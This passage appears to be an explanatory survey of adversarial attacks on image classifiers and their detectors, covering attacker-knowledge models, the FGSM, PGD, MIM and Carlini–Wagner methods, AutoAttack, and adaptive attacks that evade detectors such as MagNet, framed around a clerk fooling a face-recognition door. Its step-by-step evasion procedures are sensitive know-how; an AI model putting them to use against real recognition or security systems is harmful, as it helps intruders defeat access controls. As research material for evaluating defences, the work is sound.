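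Argos is especially easy to misread because it uses "black-box" differently from both NIST and Carlini and Wagner. Kiani and colleagues give their black-box attacker every parameter of the classifier, so he can compute exact gradients, but he does not know that the detector exists. He is stronger than NIST's black-box attacker, who has no gradients, and weaker than Carlini and Wagner's, who knows the type of detector and can train a copy. Kiani and colleagues also call the setting "limited knowledge", although it matches what Carlini and Wagner call zero knowledge.

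Ko and Lim's position in the table is based on their experiments, because their written threat model would fit anywhere in the top row. RAID is in the right-hand column only because of an argument, since Eniser and colleagues ran their experiments against static attackers.

### When one attacker knows more than another

When there are two kinds of knowledge, it is not always obvious which of two attackers knows more. Fenaux and Kerschbaum give a formal definition that represents each piece of knowledge as an oracle, an imaginary machine that takes a question and returns information. One oracle might return the classifier's scores for any image, and another the full list of parameters.

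Oracle A dominates oracle B, written B ⊏ A, if an efficient algorithm can compute B's answer from A's answer for every input. Extra rules cover answers that are sets or lists. Suppose an oracle returns the scores 0.90 for the clerk, 0.06 for a manager and 0.04 for everyone else. The attacker can find the label by picking the highest score but cannot recover the scores from the label, so scores dominate labels. Parameters dominate scores, because anyone with the parameters can run the classifier.

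An attacker with several pieces of knowledge knows at least as much as another if, for each piece the other has, he has one that dominates it. Some attackers cannot be ranked this way. For example, if one knows only the classifier's architecture and another knows only its scores for a photograph, neither can work out what the other knows. Fenaux and Kerschbaum draw the ordering as a Hasse diagram, which places each oracle above the ones it dominates and leaves incomparable ones unconnected.

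The ordering describes what an attacker can compute, not what is useful to him. Fenaux and Kerschbaum distinguish training data, other data from the same distribution, and data from elsewhere. None of the three dominates another, because no algorithm can turn one collection of photographs into a different one. An attacker would still prefer the company's training photographs to unrelated ones.

They define three levels of attacker knowledge about defences. An attacker with full awareness knows the defence's algorithm and parameters. One with partial awareness knows the algorithm but not the parameters of this particular copy. An attacker at the third level knows only a list of defences the company might be using. The first two levels correspond closely to Carlini and Wagner's perfect and limited knowledge.

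The same definition also shows how knowledge of the classifier can turn into knowledge of the inspector. Take the kernel-density detector, one of the ten that Carlini and Wagner attacked. If the classifier gives an input x the label t, the detector computes

K(x) = (1/|X_t|) Σ exp(−|h(x) − h(s)|²/σ²),

where X_t is the set of training images with label t, the sum runs over the images s in that set, h(x) is the list of values in the classifier's final hidden layer, and σ is a constant. K(x) is high if x produces similar hidden values to many training images, and the inspector flags x if K(x) falls below a threshold. This detector has no trained parameters of its own. An attacker who holds the classifier, the training data, the formula and σ can compute every score exactly, even if the company has never shown him the detector.

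Similarly, the attacker in Ko and Lim's threat model has the classifier's parameters and the training samples, which are all that the inspector uses to compute its saliency maps. If he also learns the inspector's design, he can compute the same maps and train his own autoencoders on them. These would differ from the inspector's, because training normally starts from random values, but they would probably be similar enough to practise attacks on. The main thing a defender could keep secret is therefore the design, which Ko and Lim have published.

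### Which information about the classifier helps most

To find out how much each kind of information helps an attacker, Fenaux and Kerschbaum selected 20 of 83 recent papers on attacks against image classifiers and compared the results those 20 reported on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Success here means the share of altered images that the classifier gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong anyway. The following figures are for undefended ImageNet classifiers.

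| What the attacker has | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Parameters | above 95% |
| Scores only | 98.5% |
| Labels only | 99.49% |
| Training data and training function, but no access to the classifier | 72.4%, 79.65% and 93.48% in three attacks |

The table shows that almost any attacker who can get answers from an undefended classifier can fool it. It is not evidence that labels are more useful to an attacker than parameters, because the attacks used different norms and budgets. An attacker with the parameters can also compute the labels, so he can do whatever a labels-only attacker does.

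Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that information about the model matters most and that its availability determines how much any other information is worth to the attacker. An attacker with the parameters gains little from also having the training data, but one who relies on transfer needs the data and the training procedure to build a good surrogate. Most of the transfer attacks in the survey use the defender's own training function, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum object that the papers leave this assumption out of their threat models.

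Their evidence on training data comes mainly from CIFAR-10. A transfer attack that used the training data succeeded 92.62% of the time, within about seven percentage points of the best attack that had the classifier's parameters. A transfer attack that used only data from elsewhere succeeded 47.19% of the time. The two transfer attacks also used different algorithms against different networks, so the data may explain only part of the gap. In the ImageNet table, the success rates of the three transfer attacks differ by 21 percentage points with the same information, which gives an idea of how much the algorithm and budget can matter.

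Transfer is harder against classifiers trained to resist attacks. On five such CIFAR-10 networks, the better transfer attack succeeded between 21.6% and 52.2% of the time. (The survey gives the average as 47.52%, but the five figures average 42.52%.) Attacks that used the network's parameters averaged about 42% on a different set of defended networks. Fenaux and Kerschbaum consider the two kinds of attack very similar in strength against defended networks, but this is hard to establish without testing both on the same ones.

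The attacker had no information about a defence in any of the 83 papers, so the survey's ranking applies only to knowledge of the classifier. Evidence about knowledge of the inspector must come from other sources.

### Attacking an inspector with a share of the data

The simplest of Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge tests concerns a detector by Grosse and colleagues, which adds an eleventh label, "adversarial", to the ten digit labels of MNIST. The defender trains a single network on both normal digits and attack examples, and it serves as both classifier and detector. An attacker who doesn't know the network's parameters therefore lacks the parameters of both.

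Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training set in half and trained one network with this defence on each half. Using full access to the first network, they built adversarial digits against it and tested them on the second, which represented the defender's network. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with a mean L2 distortion of 5.3. When they repeated the procedure with two networks that had no detector, it also succeeded 98% of the time, with a distortion of 5.1. The detector therefore increased the distortion by about 4% but did not reduce the attack's success rate.

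Hiding the parameters made much more difference than adding the detector. An attacker who could see the parameters of an ordinary network needed a mean distortion of only 2.05, compared with 5.1 for one who had to rely on transfer. (The comparison is rough, because the networks in the transfer test had only half the training data.)

These are large perturbations. Carlini and Wagner, discussing another detector, say that people begin to notice something wrong with a digit at a distortion of 3.81. The usual L∞ budget of 0.1 for MNIST allows an L2 distortion of at most 2.8, so an attacker limited to that budget could not use a typical adversarial digit from this test, with or without a detector. The result shows that the detector adds little to the distortion an attacker needs, but not that an attacker with half the data can get past an inspector without people noticing the changes.

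Carlini and Wagner tested three other detectors in a similar way. If a detector was separate from the classifier, they still let the attacker know the classifier, because they wanted to measure what the detector added.

| Detector | What the attacker lacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A network that reads the classifier's hidden layers | The trained detector | 84% success, or 98% with 28% more distortion |
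| Kernel density | The defender's 95% of the training data | Success at the same distortion as with full knowledge |
| Dropout (random changes to the classifier) | The randomized classifier's parameters | 90% success, or 98% with 15% more distortion |

The figures are for MNIST, even though, according to the paper, the designers of the detector in the first row claimed robustness only on CIFAR-10.

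The kernel-density result shows that an attacker may need little data. The defender built the detector from 95% of the MNIST training set, and the attacker built his own from the remaining 5%, which is 3,000 digits, or about 300 per label. K(x) is an average, and an average over 300 typical digits is usually close to an average over 5,700. The detector raised the distortion the attacker needed from 2.05 to 3.81, but keeping the training data secret did not raise it further.

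In all these tests the attacker's data came from the same collection as the defender's, which is about as good as surrogate data can be. The clerk would have only portraits from the company website. They show the right people, but probably with better lighting and a different camera from the phone pictures that the door receives. The survey's 47.19% for an attack with unrelated data suggests that such differences could weaken his attack considerably, though no result here measures the effect on an inspector.

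The dropout detector runs the classifier many times, randomly switching off some of its neurons each time, and flags the input if the results vary too much. Even a perfect-knowledge attacker cannot predict which neurons will be off, so he has to find a perturbation that works for nearly any choice. Such perturbations also tend to work on networks with different parameters, which is why hiding the parameters adds little protection. Carlini and Wagner count this in the detector's favour, because an attack with full knowledge is nearly as hard as one without the parameters.

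Eniser and colleagues use randomness differently in P-RAID, an extension of their detector. They train a pool of detectors, each of which reads a different random selection of the classifier's neurons, and pick one at random for every input. They argue that an attacker cannot prepare for all of them, partly because an input that fools one may be impossible to adapt to another. The transfer rates of 84% and 98% between hidden-layer detectors are a reason to doubt this argument, but both detectors read the same layers. An attack may transfer less well between detectors that read different neurons.

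## How FGSM, PGD and the momentum iterative method build an adversarial input

FGSM, PGD and MIM, the three methods in Ko and Lim's tests, let an attacker who has the classifier's parameters alter an image by following the gradient of the loss. They differ in the number of steps and in how they choose the direction of each step.

The budget ε limits the total change to the image, and the step size α is how far the attack moves each pixel in a single step.

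### One large step: FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method. Its formula is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)),

where J is the loss, y is the right label and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0. In practice, the attacker does the following:

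1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the original image.
2. Brighten every pixel with a positive entry by ε, and darken every pixel with a negative entry by ε.
3. Clip any value that has gone below 0 or above 1.

The loss gradient at the three-pixel image from earlier, (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), is (2, −3, 0.5). With ε = 0.04, FGSM produces (0.54, 0.16, 0.84) and raises the loss by about 0.04 × (2 + 3 + 0.5) = 0.22.

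The method ignores the size of each gradient entry because an L∞ budget limits each pixel's change separately, so there is no reason to change any pixel by less than the limit. An L2 budget limits the combined change across all pixels. For that case, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes a variant that moves along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε. With an L2 budget of 0.05, this variant would change the three pixels by about 0.027, −0.041 and 0.007.

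FGSM is easiest to understand on a linear score, s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where a positive score means one label and a negative score the other. The gradient of this score is the list of weights. To lower the score, the attacker moves each pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, and the score falls by

ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

If the n weights have an average size of m, the score falls by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Suppose a logistic classifier has 784 weights of size 0.05, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, and gives the digit a score of 2.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. With ε = 0.1, the score can fall by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92 (ignoring clipping) to −1.92, which lowers the probability to 0.13.

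If each pixel instead moved up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the effects would cancel out, and the score would typically change by only about 0.14. The attack changes it 28 times as much because every pixel's change pushes the score in the same direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers make them behave almost linearly to ease training. At the same ε, FGSM made one of their MNIST networks misclassify 89.4% of digits.

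Why FGSM works is less certain than that it works. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examines networks that are exactly linear within each of many regions of the input space. It finds that the path from an image to its FGSM version crosses many of these regions, significantly more than a path in a random direction. The gradient at the original image may therefore be a poor guide to how the network behaves after a large step.

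### Many small steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent recomputes the gradient as the image changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it a standard test. If xₜ is the image after t steps, the next image is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))).

The symbol Π stands for projection, which replaces an image outside the budget with the nearest image inside it. For an L∞ budget, projection clips each pixel separately. If the budget is 0.03 and a pixel that started at 0.50 reaches 0.54 after a step, projection sets it to 0.53. For an L2 budget, projection scales down the whole perturbation. If the perturbation's L2 norm is twice the budget, projection halves every entry.

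The full procedure is as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random image within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

An attacker can then restart from another random image and keep whichever result works. Restarts help because PGD follows the gradient from the current image, which may lead to a local maximum of the loss that is too low for the attack to succeed. Suppose an attacker can change one pixel by an amount a between −1 and 1, the loss rises by 0.2a + a² − 0.5a³, and the attack needs a rise of more than 1. The gradient at a = 0 is positive, so PGD starting there climbs to a = 1, where the rise is only 0.7. The rise is 1.3 at a = −1, but PGD gets there only if it starts below about −0.09. A random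 start falls in that range about 45% of the time, so at least one of five random starts succeeds about 95% of the time.

Mądry and colleagues attacked MNIST digits with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.01. FGSM alone cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, so PGD could lower it only a little further. The difference between the two attacks is visible on a network that they had made resistant by training it on PGD inputs, a technique called adversarial training.

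| Attack on the resistant MNIST network | Starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% |

The attack in the last row computes 2,000 gradients per image, while FGSM computes one. It fools the network on 10.7% of digits, compared with 4.4% for FGSM. On a resistant CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

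They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses were very similar. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does. If so, a classifier that withstood PGD would withstand every such attack.

### Adding momentum: MIM

Dong and colleagues designed the momentum iterative method to keep a steadier course than PGD. Instead of following only the latest gradient, it keeps a running total g of the gradients so far:

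gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The running total of gradients starts at zero, and the decay factor μ sets how much of it carries over to each step. At μ = 0 only the current gradient counts, and at μ = 1 all gradients so far count equally. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, prevents one unusually large gradient from dominating the total.

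The momentum iterative method (MIM) sets its step size α to ε/T, where T is the number of steps. Together, the T steps cannot move a pixel by more than ε, so MIM needs no projection to stay within an L∞ budget of ε.

Ko and Lim print the formulas for PGD and MIM with ε in place of α, so ε stands for both the step size and the budget. Taken literally, their PGD would use up the whole budget in its first step, as FGSM does. Their MIM has no projection, so it could move a pixel by ten times the budget in ten steps. This is probably a notation error. At ε = 0.1, PGD fooled their classifier more than twice as often as FGSM did, which suggests that PGD took smaller steps. Anyone who wants to repeat the tests needs to know α and the number of steps as well as ε.

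### The three methods on a curved loss

On a linear score with two labels, the three methods agree. The signs of the gradient are the same everywhere, so PGD and MIM keep moving each pixel in the direction that FGSM chose, until they reach the same corner of the budget. (PGD needs enough steps to get there.)

They can disagree when the loss is curved. Suppose an attacker can change two pixels by amounts a and b, measured so that the budget is ε = 1. The loss rises by

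L(a, b) = a − 2a² + b,

and the classifier changes its label when L exceeds 1. Raising b always helps, but raising a helps only up to 0.25. The gradient is (1 − 4a, 1).

The gradient at the origin is (1, 1), so FGSM moves to (1, 1), where L = 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The attack fails even though it has used the whole budget.

The table shows PGD from the origin with α = 0.25, and MIM with the same step size and μ = 1.

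| Step | PGD (a, b) | L | MIM (a, b) | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.375 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.375 |
| 2 | (0.25, 0.50) | 0.625 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.500 |
| 3 | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.875 | (0.50, 0.75) | 0.750 |
| 4 | (0.25, 1.00) | 1.125 | (0.25, 1.00) | 1.125 |

After one step, the gradient for a is zero, so PGD changes only b. It keeps raising b and succeeds at the fourth step.

MIM overshoots. Its first two normalized gradients, (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), add up to (0.5, 1.5). Because the total for a is still positive, MIM moves a on to 0.5. The normalized gradient there is (−0.5, 0.5), which brings the total for a to zero, so a stays at 0.5 for one step. The next gradient makes that total negative, and a returns to 0.25. Both methods end at the highest point within the budget.

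The step size matters as much as the choice of method. If PGD used α = 1, equal to the budget, it would go to (1, 1), then alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 1), and L would alternate between 0 and 1. A tester who used these settings might conclude that the classifier was secure, even though a smaller step defeats it.

### Borrowing gradients from a surrogate

All three methods need a gradient, a label and a budget. PGD and MIM also need a step size and a number of steps, and MIM needs μ. An untargeted attack adds each step to raise the loss on the correct label, while a targeted attack subtracts it to lower the loss on the label the attacker wants. The clerk would use the manager's name as y\* and subtract. None of the methods requires any information about the inspector.

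An attacker who can't see the classifier can run any of the three on a surrogate instead. (Another option is to estimate gradients by sending queries.)

To measure transfer, Dong and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that seven networks all labelled correctly. They built untargeted adversarial inputs on one network and tried them on the others. The L∞ budget was 16/255, and PGD-style attacks and MIM each took ten steps. The table gives the success rates for inputs built on Inception v3. "Iterative FGSM" is PGD without a random start.

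| Network under attack | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 itself | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

Iterative FGSM is stronger than FGSM against the surrogate, the network whose gradients it uses, but usually weaker against other networks. It transferred less well than FGSM in 22 of the 24 pairings tested. The momentum iterative method (MIM) matches iterative FGSM's perfect success rate on the surrogate and roughly doubles its transfer rate.

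"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" explains why MIM's images transfer better than iterative FGSM's by comparing an attack to training. The attacker "trains" an image on the surrogate and "tests" it on the real classifier. Taking many steps that each follow the latest gradient can overfit the image to quirks of the surrogate, such as a small region of wrong labels that the real classifier does not share. Momentum carries the image past some of these regions. In the paper's experiments, successive steps of MIM pointed in more similar directions than those of iterative FGSM. Iterative FGSM's images also transferred gradually less well as the number of steps grew, while MIM's did not.

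They also mention the simpler possibility that steadier steps produce a perturbation with a larger L2 norm. In that case, the attacker may gain better transfer but make the perturbation easier to detect. Ko and Lim's detector did have a slightly higher AUC against MIM than against PGD at every budget, but the largest difference was under 0.01.

Several surrogates work better than one, for the same reason that more training data usually helps. Dong and colleagues averaged the scores of three networks and ran MIM on the average. These inputs fooled Inception v3, which was not among the three, 87.9% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the best single surrogate. With six surrogates, MIM inputs fooled the three adversarially trained networks 23.3% to 40.3% of the time.

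The momentum iterative method (MIM) won both attack tracks of a 2017 contest, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum* (2022) describes later methods that improve on it by looking ahead before each step or smoothing out variation between gradients. Testing an inspector against MIM therefore no longer shows how well it handles the best transfer attacks.

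### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM, PGD and MIM fix the budget and look for a high loss within it. The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), instead fixes the result the attacker wants and looks for the smallest change that produces it. It uses gradient descent to minimize

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′),

where

ℓ(x′) = max(highest score of any other label − score of the target label, −κ).

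The scores here are logits, which the network computes before converting them into probabilities. The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second pushes the classification towards the target label.

Suppose the clerk's photograph scores 5.0 for the clerk and 2.0 for the manager, so ℓ = 3.0. The attack alters the photograph until the scores are, say, 3.9 and 4.0. With κ = 0, ℓ is now at its minimum of 0, and the attack can improve only by making the perturbation smaller. With κ = 2, the attack continues until the manager's score leads by 2, which makes the altered photograph more likely to still work despite small differences between a surrogate and the real classifier.

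The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the attack tends to leave the photograph almost unchanged, and if it is too large, the distance term has little effect. The attacker finds a good value by binary search, which requires running the whole optimization several times. A change of variables keeps all pixel values between 0 and 1.

Carlini and Wagner's attack can produce much smaller perturbations than FGSM. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, it needed a mean L2 distortion of 0.169. FGSM with an L∞ budget of 8/255 changes nearly every pixel value by the full amount, which gives an L2 distortion of about 1.7.

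### Why a list of algorithms is not a threat model

Ko and Lim define their attacker partly by method, assuming he uses state-of-the-art attacks such as FGSM, PGD or MIM. Other papers define the attacker by what he may submit, which makes an algorithm only a way of searching the allowed inputs. For Mądry and colleagues, the attack model is a set of allowed perturbations. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) likewise defines the threat model as the set of all valid inputs within distance ε of the original.

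FGSM produces one of the many images that a perturbation budget allows. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible brightness levels. A budget of 0.1 allows each pixel at least 26 values, so at least 26⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10¹¹⁰⁹, fit within it.

In the curved example, PGD and MIM both ended at (0.25, 1), but (0.40, 0.95) also works, with L = 1.03. An attacker can submit either point without exceeding the budget, and an inspector that learned to recognize the first might miss the second.

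Nobody can test 10¹¹⁰⁹ images, but testing only PGD inputs can miss the worst case for an inspector, which is an input in the budget that fools the classifier and also looks normal. None of the three methods searches for such an input. Mądry and colleagues conjecture roughly that PGD finds the worst case, but they mean the worst case for the classifier's loss, and the image with the highest loss need not be the hardest to detect. Ko and Lim's inspector, for example, detected PGD inputs more easily than FGSM inputs, although PGD was much better at fooling the classifier.

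A stronger static attack can be enough to expose the problem. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt several published detectors and tested them against the simple attacks FGSM and JSMA, which changes a small number of pixels, and then against their own. In every test in the table, the attacker ignored the detector.

| Detector | FGSM and JSMA | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| Network that reads hidden layers (CIFAR-10) | 99% | 81%, with 28% false positives |
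| Dropout (MNIST) | 96%, with under 1% false positives | 75% |
| Extra "adversarial" label (MNIST) | nearly 100% | 98.5% |

The detector in the first row comes from Metzen and colleagues' *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017). With a false-positive rate of 28%, it would turn away about 2,800 of the 10,000 photographs taken at the server-room door each month, and about one attack in five would still get through. The comparison is imperfect because Carlini and Wagner do not give the false-positive rate that goes with the 99%. They also found the detector very hard to train, so a better-trained copy might have done better.

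The gap also varies between detectors. It is small for the extra label on MNIST, and the dropout detector caught 95% of Carlini–Wagner inputs on CIFAR-10. A designer therefore can't correct for a weak test by subtracting a standard amount from the detection rate.

Naming the algorithm still leaves much of the attack unspecified. Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, built a detector that predicts each pixel from its neighbours and flags images with large prediction errors. They tested it on MNIST against PGD at many budgets, using an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The detector raised no false alarms in any test. The table gives its true-positive rate.

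| ε | PGD on the ordinary network | PGD on the resistant network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 84.8% |

This detector detects PGD in some settings but not in others. At ε = 0.3, the result depends almost entirely on which network the attacker targeted. Schöttle and colleagues observed that attacks on the resistant network change pixels more evenly, so each pixel is easier to predict from its neighbours.

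### Standard attack suites in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually test classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled because so many published defences had failed under better testing. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it the most reliable evaluation to date, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the current standard tool. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses it for both L∞ and L2 budgets.

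The four attacks are:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss;
- Auto-PGD on a different loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn;
- FAB, which looks for a small change that produces a chosen wrong label;
- Square Attack, which needs no gradients and sends up to 5,000 queries per image.

Auto-PGD removes the need to choose a step size. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best image so far. In the curved example, where PGD with α = 1 alternated between 0 and 1, halving the step twice and restarting from (0, 1) leads to (0.25, 1), where the attack succeeds.

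The second loss deals with a different failure. When a classifier is almost certain of the right label, the gradient of the cross-entropy can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD stops moving. A designer can cause this, even by accident, by multiplying all the scores by a large number, which doesn't change any label. Croce and Hein therefore use the difference of logits ratio. In its untargeted form, for an image that the classifier still labels correctly, this is

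−(highest score − second-highest score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Scores of 5, 2 and 1 give −3/4, and so do scores of 500, 200 and 100.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from published papers. For all but two, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was more than ten percentage points lower. They present AutoAttack as a minimal test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

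Fixed-step PGD remains common in papers, but *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that its results are sensitive to settings and implementation. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks under the same query limit and found that very few outperformed the rest. If a paper reports using PGD without specifying the settings and implementation, the attack may therefore have been a weak version.

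AutoAttack can overestimate robustness when a defence changes what counts as a successful attack. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, examined a CIFAR-10 classifier that has a dummy label for each real one. Attacks tend to push an image of a cat into "dummy cat", which the system then translates back to "cat". AutoAttack is designed only to move the image away from "cat", so the image often ends up in "dummy cat". The classifier's accuracy was 58.61% under AutoAttack but fell to 29.52% under an attack that avoided both labels.

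An attacker gains nothing from a misclassified input if the inspector rejects it. AutoAttack's objectives cover only the classifier, so an inspector that does well against it has passed a demanding test, but only against static attackers, which don't try to evade the inspector.

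## Attackers who know how the inspector works

An adaptive attacker needs an image that fools the classifier and that the detector scores as normal. He therefore looks for an x′ that meets three conditions at once:

C(x′) ≠ y, s(x′) ≤ t and D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here s(x′) is the detector's score and t is the threshold above which the inspector rejects an input. A targeted attacker replaces the first condition with C(x′) = y\*, and a static attacker ignores the second.

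Having to pass the inspector as well can only shrink the set of images that work, so a detector never makes the attacker's task easier, but it may not make the task much harder. Suppose an attacker can brighten two pixels by amounts a and b, each at most the budget ε, and the label changes when a + b exceeds 0.18. The detector uses only the first pixel, giving the image a score of 0.2 + 5a, and the inspector rejects scores above 0.5. Without the detector, any budget above 0.09 is enough. With it, the attacker has to keep a at 0.06 or less and change the second pixel more, which takes a budget above 0.12.

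The detector therefore raises the required budget by a third. If the attacker's budget is 0.10, the detector stops him completely. If it is 0.15, the detector stops FGSM, which would brighten both pixels by 0.15 and get a score of 0.95, but not an attacker who knows how the score works.

To measure a detector's effect, some researchers cap the distortion an attacker can add and record how often the attack succeeds, while others measure how much distortion a successful attack needs.

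### Training a detector against its own attacker

*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* contains an early test of this kind. The detector is a small network that reads one of the classifier's hidden layers and estimates the probability that the image is adversarial. Metzen and colleagues first trained it on normal images and images from a static attack. They then simulated what they call a dynamic attacker, who knows the parameters of both networks and tries to raise the classifier's loss while lowering the detector's estimate. A weight between 0 and 1 balances the two aims.

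The test used CIFAR-10 and let the attacker change each pixel value by at most 1/255. At weights of 0.3 and 0.4, the detector did little better than guessing, and the classifier labelled fewer than 30% of the altered images correctly, compared with 91.3% of normal images. The same kind of detector had been over 90% accurate against every static attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 10%.

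Metzen and colleagues then trained a second detector against the dynamic attacker. Throughout training, the attacker adapted to the current version of the detector, using a new random weight each time. The resulting detector was more than 70% accurate whatever weight the attacker chose.

That is a clear improvement, but 70% accuracy would be too low for most inspectors. If the detector made mistakes equally often on normal and adversarial images, it would flag 30% of the normal ones. The test also used the same attacker that the detector had trained against.

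Metzen and colleagues offer two explanations for the improvement. Training may have left fewer images that fool both networks, or it may have made those images harder for a gradient method to find. Only the first would protect the system against an attacker with a better search method.

Wang and colleagues note that a system can hide the detector's output from its users. Hiding it helps less if the attacker can buy the detector or train a copy.

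### Ten detectors under full knowledge

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors, and an attacker who knew the parameters of both the classifier and the detector evaded all of them. The table gives the mean L2 distortion needed for a targeted attack in the tests where they report a comparable figure.

| Detector | Images | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" label | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
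| Separate network that reads the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network that reads hidden layers (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

Metzen and colleagues' detector raised the distortion that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed by 34%, but only to 0.227, far below the roughly 1.7 that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows. People could not tell the altered images from the originals. However, Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector trained only on a static attack. Their result confirms the failure that Metzen and colleagues had already found, but does not directly test the version trained against a dynamic attacker.

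Some of the other detectors relied on peculiarities of MNIST. One used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a combination of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the training images. Adversarial digits put unusual weight on the patterns that vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are nearly always exactly zero in a normal MNIST digit. An attack makes some of them slightly positive. An attacker who knows this can avoid those patterns. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, adversarial and normal images did not differ on this measure even when the attacker ignored the detector.

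The kernel density detector also worked only on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image looked more typical than the original 80% of the time, so an attacker would not need to know about the detector to evade it.

Two more detectors failed even against attackers who had not adapted to them. One applied principal component analysis to the classifier's hidden layers, and its first stage caught 62% of adversarial MNIST digits while flagging 37% of normal ones. The other used a statistical test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), to decide whether a batch of images came from the same distribution as normal ones. It could not distinguish 100 adversarial digits from normal digits, and it failed on CIFAR-10 even with a batch of 10,000 images.

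The remaining two defences changed what the classifier receives. One blurred the image by averaging each pixel with its neighbours, which undid 80% of static attacks that had only just changed the label. An attacker who knew about the blur could treat it as another layer of the network and needed no extra distortion to get past it. The other defence reduced each digit to a few principal components. This made one type of network nearly three times harder to attack, but it was still easier to attack than almost any ordinary convolutional network, the usual type for images.

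The results show that good performance against a static attacker is a poor guide to performance against one who knows how the detector works. On MNIST, the first two detectors in the table caught about 98% of static attacks, yet an attacker with full knowledge beat both every time with 10% to 13% more distortion. The ten detectors date from 2016 and 2017, so the results cannot show that every later design will fail.

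### Keeping the parameters secret

If an attacker with full knowledge usually wins, a designer might try to withhold some of that knowledge. Meng and Chen (2017) take this approach in *MagNet*. They argue that security against an attacker who has every parameter is out of reach for now, and aim instead for security in a grey-box setting. Their attacker knows everything about the classifier, as well as MagNet's structure, training data and training procedure, but not MagNet's trained parameters.

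MagNet's detectors send each image through an autoencoder and reject it if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original, or if the classifier's probabilities change too much. If the image passes, MagNet's "reformer" gives the classifier a rebuilt version, which should have lost any small perturbation. The designer trains several different autoencoders and the system picks one at random, so that the attacker doesn't know which one is in use.

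Meng and Chen tested MagNet on CIFAR-10 with eight autoencoders. The classifier's accuracy was essentially zero when the attacker had built the adversarial images against the autoencoder MagNet was using, and between 90.5% and 94.1% when the attacker had used a different one. When MagNet chose one of the eight at random, accuracy was about 81%.

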